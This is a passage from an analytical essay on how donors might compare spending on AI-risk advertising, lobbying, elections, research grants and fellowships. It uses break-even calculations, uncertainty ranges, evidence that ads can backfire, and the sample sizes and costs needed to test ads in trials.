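The respondents' answers on policy drew the most criticism. They valued a five-point improvement in US AI policy at about $8.1 million, the same value they gave to 65 researchers. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* defines this improvement as moving the expected policy from the 50th percentile of possible outcomes to the 55th, as judged by the respondent. One commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought $8 million was absurdly low given the power of the US government. Alexander mostly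 agreed, but replied that the best think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so a good grantmaker might be able to buy such an improvement for $8 million.

A donor who thinks the respondents undervalued government should also place a higher value on anything that influences it, including lobbying and perhaps advertising. Alexander separated respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience, and the answers hardly changed. But both groups read the same blog, so they may share blind spots.

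Guessing the risk reduced per dollar puts every use of money in the same unit, which removes the need for exchange rates, but nobody can check the guesses. One donor might think $1 million of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, and another by one in a billion. An experiment can measure whether an ad changes opinions, but not whether it makes extinction less likely.

Economists have tried to calculate what such a reduction is worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of around $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if future generations count for nothing.

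This doesn't help a donor choose between advertising and research. Valuing the removal of a 1% risk at $100,000 for each of about 340 million Americans gives a total of $34 trillion. At that value, an $8 million ad campaign is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in 400 million. A fellowship programme of the same size would also pass this test, as would almost anything that isn't useless or harmful. If the fellowships reduced the risk ten times as much as the ads, both would look like excellent investments, but the fellowships would still be the better choice. Jones's result depends on how effective the spending is, which donors don't know.

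### What a persuaded person would have to be worth

The break-even value is the worth a persuaded person must have for advertising to match another use of the same money. It doesn't settle what a persuaded person is worth, but it turns a vague question into one that a donor can have an opinion about:

break-even value = price per persuaded person / price of one unit of the alternative

If $100,000 funds one researcher for a year, the same money spent on advertising at $100 per person persuades 1,000 people. For the advertising to match the value of the research, each persuaded person must be worth about two hours of the researcher's time, given a working year of about 2,000 hours. At $3.41 per person, the money persuades about 29,000 people, and each must be worth only about four minutes.

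The table shows how many persuaded people would cost as much as one unit of each alternative, including at the $30 price.

| Alternative | At $100 per person | At $30 | At $3.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year ($100,000) | 1,000 | 3,300 | 29,000 |
| One MATS place ($25,000) | 250 | 830 | 7,300 |
| One British parliamentarian's signature ($20,000) | 200 | 670 | 5,900 |
| Taking part in one congressional race ($1.2 million) | 12,000 | 40,000 | 350,000 |

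A donor who prefers advertising at $30 per person to the signature must think that 670 people who favour regulation for some weeks are worth more than one politician who has publicly called for it. That is plausible if those people live in one marginal constituency shortly before an election, but not if they are spread across a country where most people already agree.

The $3.41 column is also based on opinions measured within two days of the ad, while the other two columns use opinions measured after five weeks. If opinions fade as fast as they did in Chen's chatbot study, about 11,000 of the 29,000 people in the first row will still be persuaded after five weeks. A researcher's work might still be useful in five years, or it might never be useful.

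Advertising can also compete directly with lobbying, because constituents' emails sometimes win signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author estimate persuaded 5 to 10 parliamentarians, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If about 2% of persuaded people wrote to their representatives, the same rate as ControlAI's subscribers when asked, $100,000 of advertising at $3.41 per person would produce 587 emails and at best about half a signature. At $100 per person, it would produce 20 emails and at best a fiftieth of a signature. The same money spent on direct briefings wins between 3 and 10 signatures, even when the cost of ControlAI's whole staff is included.

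Even this is generous to advertising, because the 2% comes from people who had joined a mailing list. Briefing politicians is a much cheaper way to get them to sign a statement. Advertising could still be the better use of money if politicians who have signed need public support before they will risk a vote, because counting only new signatures might then understate the value of emails and polls.

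A donor who prefers research to advertising and lobbying must think that better knowledge will reduce the risk without a change in the law, or that politicians will need that knowledge once they act. The case for fellowships depends on the same belief, but a new researcher may take years to do valuable work. If the most dangerous systems are only a year or two away, much of that work will come too late, while an ad campaign can run next month.

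A donor to an election campaign must believe that a different winner would vote differently and that money can change who wins. Matsusaka's results support the first belief. The second is doubtful in general elections, where Kalla and Broockman estimate that campaigns' persuasive effect is zero. In a primary, Bores lost even though the safety network outspent Leading the Future.

### What the next dollar buys

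All these prices are averages, but a new donor pays the price of the next unit. ControlAI puts the odds of a ban at 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. This implies a cost of $5 million for each of the first ten percentage points and $22.5 million for each of the next twenty.

Alexander's survey illustrates this distinction. Respondents valued a typical MATS graduate at $125,000, while an additional place costs $20,000 to $25,000, so MATS appears to create about $5 of value for each $1 it spends on expansion. One commenter objected that the programme admits the best applicants first, so an additional graduate must be worse than a typical one. The commenter with knowledge of MATS's costs replied that mentors choose their own scholars by very different criteria, that an additional place sometimes allows the programme to support another mentor, and that staff often misjudge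 who will do well. Even if applicants did form a single ranking, the commenter thought the next scholar might be worth somewhat under 80% of a typical one, which would reduce the apparent return from about fivefold to fourfold. Quality would have to fall much more steeply to eliminate it. But the survey didn't ask about graduates who would have become researchers anyway, and accounting for them could eliminate the apparent return.

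Britain has a limited number of parliamentarians to lobby. The 125 signatories are about 8.9% of them, which implies a total of roughly 1,400. If ControlAI met every one and kept persuading about half, it would have around 700 signatures. The remaining 575 would cost $11.5 million at $20,000 each, but the price would surely rise, because the politicians who answered an unexpected email first were probably the most interested. Any further money would have to go to other countries or to harder requests, such as voting for a bill.

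Good opportunities for election spending are also limited. Stan reports that Leading the Future ended the midterms with just over $20 million unspent, and that most of its roughly $10 million of general-election spending went to safe seats. WYSU (2026) reports that the New York primary drew more than $29 million from AI and tech groups on both sides. The last million probably paid for showing the same voters another ad.

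The amounts that each use of money can absorb therefore differ greatly:

| Use | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | 40 to 50 more MATS places | Several programmes over several years | Too much for now |
| Research grants | 10 researcher-years | Close to what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in 16 months | Only with new institutions or large purchases of computing power |
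| Lobbying | 5 to 10 advisers for a year | Teams in several countries for a few years | Too much without a far larger organization |
| Elections | One average race | Eight or nine average races | About twice what safety donors spent in the 2026 midterms |
| Advertising | Most of the Future of Life Institute's budget for North Carolina | Slightly more than ControlAI's plan for the United States | Possible, at rising prices |

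At $1 million, a donor can choose any of the options, and advertising must be very cheap or well timed to compete with lobbying. The donor could also spend a small part of that money on testing ads, which would improve later decisions. At $10 million, every option is still possible, but a research funder would have to find many more good applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund already approved half of the applications it didn't immediately reject, so there may not be many good ones left.

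Only elections and advertising can absorb $100 million quickly. That explains why very large donors are drawn to them, but it doesn't make a persuaded person worth more. These donors can also split their money, funding lobbyists and fellows until hiring one more is no better value than advertising, and saving some for a ballot measure or bill that will be decided by a few votes.

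## How uncertain the estimates are

The break-even comparison used prices of $100, $30 and $3.41. Each comes from multiplying and dividing several rough numbers, so a donor also needs to know how wrong it could be.

### How errors combine in a product

Suppose a price is the product of three factors, and a donor is 90% sure of each one to within a tenfold range, such as a CPM between $5 and $50. If all three factors are at the top of their ranges, the price is 1,000 times as high as if all three are at the bottom. Such extremes are unlikely if the factors are independent, because a high value of one will often be offset by a low value of another.

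A common way to calculate the combined range is to treat each factor as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The factor is then as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. This suits quantities that can't be negative and that people guess to the nearest order of magnitude. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the spreads of independent quantities combine like the sides of a right triangle. Each tenfold range is one power of ten wide, so

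combined width = √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73 powers of ten

Ten to the power of 1.73 is about 54, so the 90% range for the price is 54-fold.

The same method gives a range for an AI risk campaign. The inputs below are all assumptions chosen to cover most of the evidence in earlier sections. The calculation also assumes that the ad would move opinion by 10 points in a survey experiment, about as much as two of the real campaign ads did in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The field discount applies to the combined effect of all the showings.

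| Factor | Assumed median | Assumed 90% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | $15 | $5 to $45 | 19% |
| Showings per person | 3 | 1 to 9 | 19% |
| Field discount | 5% | 1% to 25% | 42% |
| Retention at five weeks | 15% | 5% to 45% | 19% |

(The shares are of the variance of the logarithm of the price, and don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

The median price per person still persuaded after five weeks is

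$0.015 × 3 / (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.15) = $60

and the 90% range runs from $5 to $725, which is 146-fold. The published $100 is well inside it, and so are the chatbot prices of $48 to $74, so the evidence can't show that one method is cheaper than the other.

The field discount contributes the most uncertainty, as it did when only the CPM varied alongside it. If an experiment showed that the discount was 5%, the range would narrow to $9 to $400. A campaign can fix both the CPM and the number of showings itself, which would narrow the range about as much.

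The factors may not be independent, though. People who half-watch an ad probably take in less of it and forget it sooner. If the field discount and retention rose and fell exactly together, the range would widen to between $3 and $1,360. Other links would narrow the range. For example, unskippable ads cost more to show but probably lose less of their effect, so a high CPM would tend to come with a better field discount.

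### Why an average price misleads

Under these assumptions, the mean price is about $189 per person persuaded, three times the median, because a few very high prices pull it up. The same assumptions give an average of 52 people persuaded per $1,000. Dividing $1,000 by the mean price gives only about five, which underestimates that average.

A donor who wants to persuade as many people as possible should use the expected number of people persuaded, 52, rather than the average price. The average price gives the most weight to cases in which the ad hardly works, and those cases have little effect on the expected number. The expected number is well above the median of 17 because it includes a small chance that the ad does extremely well.

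The problem gets worse if the effect could be zero, which a lognormal distribution doesn't allow. Suppose an ad costs two cents per person and there are three equally likely possibilities for its effect:

| Possible effects (percentage points) | Prices | Average price | Average persuaded per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 | $4, $20 and $2,000 | $675 | 100 |
| 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0001 | $4, $20 and $20,000 | $6,675 | 100 |
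| 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1 | $4, $20 and "−$20" | $1.33 | 83 |

The ad has almost no effect in the worst case of the first row and even less in that of the second, and this difference raises the average price tenfold. In the third row, the worst case is an ad that drives people away, yet the average price looks low. When the possible effects follow a bell curve that includes zero, the average price doesn't exist. A simulation will still produce one, but running it again will give a very different figure.

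Allcott and colleagues estimate that each $1,000 of a party's Facebook ads gained it 14 net votes in 2020, with a 95% interval from −1 to 30, so the ads might have done nothing or gained up to 30 votes. Expressed as a cost per net vote, the estimate is $71, but the interval runs from $33 up to infinity and then into negative costs, which are meaningless. Estimates should therefore give the number of people persuaded per $1,000. Ads with no effect then count as zero, ads that backfire count as negative, and a donor can average the results of several campaigns.

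Some campaigners already report both votes per $1,000 and cost per vote. VoteAmerica's *2018 Cold SMS Overview* estimates that text messages from a group called NCO raised turnout among people who had requested a postal ballot by 0.21 percentage points, and reports this as 13.3 net votes per $1,000 and as $75.14 per vote.

### The chance that an ad backfires

*Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) reports a field experiment that tested canvassing, phone calls and mail on 56,000 Wisconsin voters during the 2008 presidential race. It found that the canvassers' visits possibly reduced support for their candidate and almost certainly didn't increase it. In public health, *Endorsements vs. information* cites a radio report that found no good evidence that the anti-drug messages of the 1980s changed behaviour, and suggested that they may have led more teenagers to try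 drugs.

An ad can also move different people in opposite directions. In the eight months before the 2020 election, the left-leaning nonprofit Acronym spent $8.9 million on online ads against Donald Trump in five battleground states, and did not show them to a random control group. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared turnout among 2 million voters. The ads had no detectable effect on turnout overall, though people in the treatment group got an average of 754 each. But turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump.

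The gap between the two groups is barely statistically significant, and taken alone, the fall among Trump leaners could be due to chance. Acronym would have welcomed both changes, but a similar split in support for regulation would hurt an AI safety group that needs votes from both parties.

Making separate ads for each party doesn't entirely solve this. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Firing Up the Base Can Backfire in Political Campaigns*, candidates often lose control of which messages the media amplify, so a speech meant for loyal supporters reaches swing voters. The Alliance for Secure AI's two spots could reach the wrong audiences in the same way.

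But most ads probably don't backfire. In the archive Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the 2018 ads had an average effect of 2.3 points, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 6% of the ads reduced support for their candidate. The same calculation for the 2020 ads gives less than 1%. Allcott and colleagues also found no detectable effect of political ads on polarization, and their results rule out all but very small effects.

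It therefore seems reasonable to assume a 10% chance that an untested ad about AI risk moves people in the wrong direction, and perhaps a higher chance for a frightening ad. If an ad that backfires loses as many people as a successful one wins, a 10% chance of backfiring lowers the expected number persuaded by a fifth, which is small compared with the 146-fold range in the estimates. The larger danger is that a group runs a harmful ad for months without noticing that it backfires.

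### What a trial would need

Businesses have trouble measuring the effect of their advertising, even though they can count sales. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large field experiments by American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. In the typical experiment, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company could spend heavily on such a test and still not know whether its ads had made or lost money.

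For a yes-or-no question, the number of people a trial needs in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who already hold the view and d is the effect to be detected, both as fractions. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the effect is real. The table assumes that half the public already supports the ad's position.

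| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.7 points (14% of the chatbot study's 5-point effect) | 80,000 |
| 0.55 points (average vaccine ad) | 130,000 |
| 0.05 points (1% of the 5-point effect) | 15.7 million |

Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect 14 times smaller takes 196 times as many people. A trial to detect an effect of 0.05 points would have to survey over 31 million people, more than live in the five states where the Future of Life Institute advertised. At $2.50 per answer, the cost Hewitt and colleagues assumed, the survey alone would cost $78 million.

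These figures also assume that everyone in the treatment group gets the ad. If only half do, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people. Meta's test avoids most of this problem by comparing only people who were about to get the ad.

Asking people for their views before the ads run can greatly reduce the number of people a trial needs. If the correlation between someone's earlier and later answers is r, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 cuts 80,000 people per group to 28,800, and one of 0.9 cuts it to about 15,000. Such high correlations are plausible for views of presidential candidates. USC Schaeffer Center's *The Price of Votes* describes a panel surveyed repeatedly over 17 weeks of the 2016 race. Over half its members hardly changed their views between July and November. Opinions about AI are probably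 less settled. With a correlation of 0.6, the trial would still need about 51,000 people per group. Combining several questions into one score, or asking again on several dates after the ads, makes the answers steadier and reduces the required sample further.

When no earlier survey exists, other background data, such as age, party and past votes, can partly substitute for one. These data help less with views on AI than with views on candidates, because past votes don't show what someone thinks about superintelligence.

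Randomizing by region saves on surveys but usually requires more people. Neighbours resemble each other and hear the same local news, so a thousand people in one town provide less information than a thousand scattered across the country. If 1% of the variation in opinion lies between regions, a trial that surveys 1,000 people per region needs 11 times as many people as one that randomizes individuals. Surveying 50 people per region reduces this to 1.5 times as many, but the trial then has to include thousands of regions.

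A regional trial can use official results, such as the vote on a ballot measure, which cost nothing to collect and require no survey. It can also test billboards, which an advertiser can't hide from individual passers-by. Allcott and colleagues compared the precision of several trials by their standard error in votes per 1,000 impressions. The standard error was 0.2 in their own experiment, which randomized individuals, and 8 in the Florida trial, whose confidence interval was over three points wide. Part of the gap arises because the Florida campaign showed each voter few ads, which makes any error per impression larger.

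Showing each person more ads also makes an effect easier to detect. The USC Schaeffer Center article compares small campaign experiments to testing a few milligrams of ibuprofen, too little to show what a normal pill does. If doubling the number of showings doubled the effect, the trial would need only a quarter as many people. But the result would then apply to a heavy campaign, and the donor would have to pay for one to get the same effect.

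### What a trial would cost

A trial designed to detect 0.7 points, with a correlation of 0.8 between the earlier and later surveys, needs 57,600 people to answer both. If two-thirds of those who take the first survey return for the second, as in the chatbot study, the researchers must start with 86,400. At an assumed $5 per completed survey, the surveys would cost about $720,000, or 9% of the Future of Life Institute's $8 million ceiling. Allcott and colleagues paid participants $5 for the first survey and $20 for the last, which would raise the total to about $1.6 million. The ads would add a few thousand dollars.

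A trial of this size could rule out the optimistic prices without confirming the pessimistic ones. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 points and the trial estimates it exactly. The 95% interval would run from about −0.44 to +0.54 points. At 6.3 cents for seven showings, the price of persuading one person would be at least $12, with no upper limit. The donor would learn that $9 is too low, but not whether the ad persuades anyone. That result may be enough to decide against a large campaign.

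The surveys in *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* are a good model because they appeared to have nothing to do with the ads. Researchers should also check whether the ads change who responds. In the Wisconsin experiment, canvassing made infrequent voters less likely to answer the later survey. If an ad about AI annoys some viewers so much that they stop answering, the remaining sample will make the ad look more persuasive than it was.

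### Errors that more data won't fix

A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. Kestin and Soares could repeat their survey at 50 more talks and get a very precise result, but it would still cover only people who choose to attend talks on AI and extinction.

Groups that estimate their own impact benefit from a favourable result, and they decide which costs to leave out and which survey question to count. They can make these choices honestly and still favour themselves each time. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* promotes a programme for 20 new creators with the estimate that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 minutes of viewing. That figure comes from existing channels, and more viewing data from them would make the estimate more precise without making it a better forecast for the new creators.

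Donors add another bias when they pick the option that looks best. Suppose ten groups all persuade people at a true price of $60 each, and every group publishes an independent estimate with the 146-fold uncertainty calculated above. The lowest estimate would typically be about $6. A donor who funded that group would pay about ten times the estimate for each person persuaded, even if every group was honest. Adding more groups makes the lowest estimate more misleading. The same bias arises when a campaign tests many ads and reports the winner's result. The remedy is to test the winner again on new people and use only the second result.

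Selective publication has a similar effect, because a group that tests five ads may publish only the one that worked. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this by analysing every experiment in the testing company's archive. AI safety groups could do the same by registering their tests in advance and publishing all of them.

Expert judgment is a poor substitute for testing. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, then asked 1,524 practitioners and over 21,000 members of the public to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance. The practitioners did no better than the public once the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate the effects, and neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped.

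Academics haven't done much better. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. Their predictions were never more accurate, and often less accurate, than simple rules such as assuming that the intervention would have no effect. *Politicizing mask-wearing* is a partial exception. It asked 1,034 people to forecast how well seven messages would encourage mask-wearing. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than the public, but all the groups overestimated the effects.

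This matters for the field discount, which rests on the guesses of 12 experts. If they share a bias towards optimism, the true discount is below their median of 14%, and asking another hundred experts wouldn't correct the error. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts estimated how much of a known effect would survive in the field, while most of these forecasters had to predict the effect itself. People may be better at one task than the other, but nobody has tested that for ads about AI risk.

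### Whether to calculate at all

Some funders think calculations like these do more harm than good. The AI Safety Research Fund, a small nonprofit founded in 2025 to fund research, refuses to use cost-effectiveness estimates. It calls the "math" behind them "often meaningless" and says people use it mostly to justify what they already believe. The fund prefers to hold a varied portfolio of projects, as a start-up investor would, and to judge the portfolio by how much research gets done and how many others build on that research.

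The chatbot study shows why this criticism is reasonable. The estimated cost is $7 per person with the median expert's discount and $100 with the lowest expert's. People can therefore pick the discount that suits their opinion of advertising, and readers tend to forget that the figure depended on that choice.

But a funder who doesn't calculate still has to decide how much to give to whom, and the assumptions behind that decision are harder to find. When Abramovitch and Chen published their ranking of YouTube channels, creators corrected the data within days and critics could point to the factor they rejected. One reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, approves of the three quality weights but argues that minutes of viewing are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. It would be hard to make such a specific objection to a grantmaker's intuition. The fund's position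 is more convincing for research than for advertising, because experiments can measure the effect of advertising but not what a research grant achieved.

Some decisions can be made even with a very wide range. For example, a donor who wants signatures from British parliamentarians can choose direct briefings over advertising. Even at $3.41 per person, which is below the low end of the range calculated above, advertising would win far fewer signatures than briefings for the same money.

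Other decisions depend on the donor's values. A $25,000 fellowship place costs as much as persuading 5,000 people at $5 each or 34 people at $725 each. Donors who think a place is worth more than 5,000 persuaded people should fund the fellowship, and those who think it is worth fewer than 34 should buy the ads. Most donors will fall in between, and they can't use this calculation to choose until someone runs a trial.
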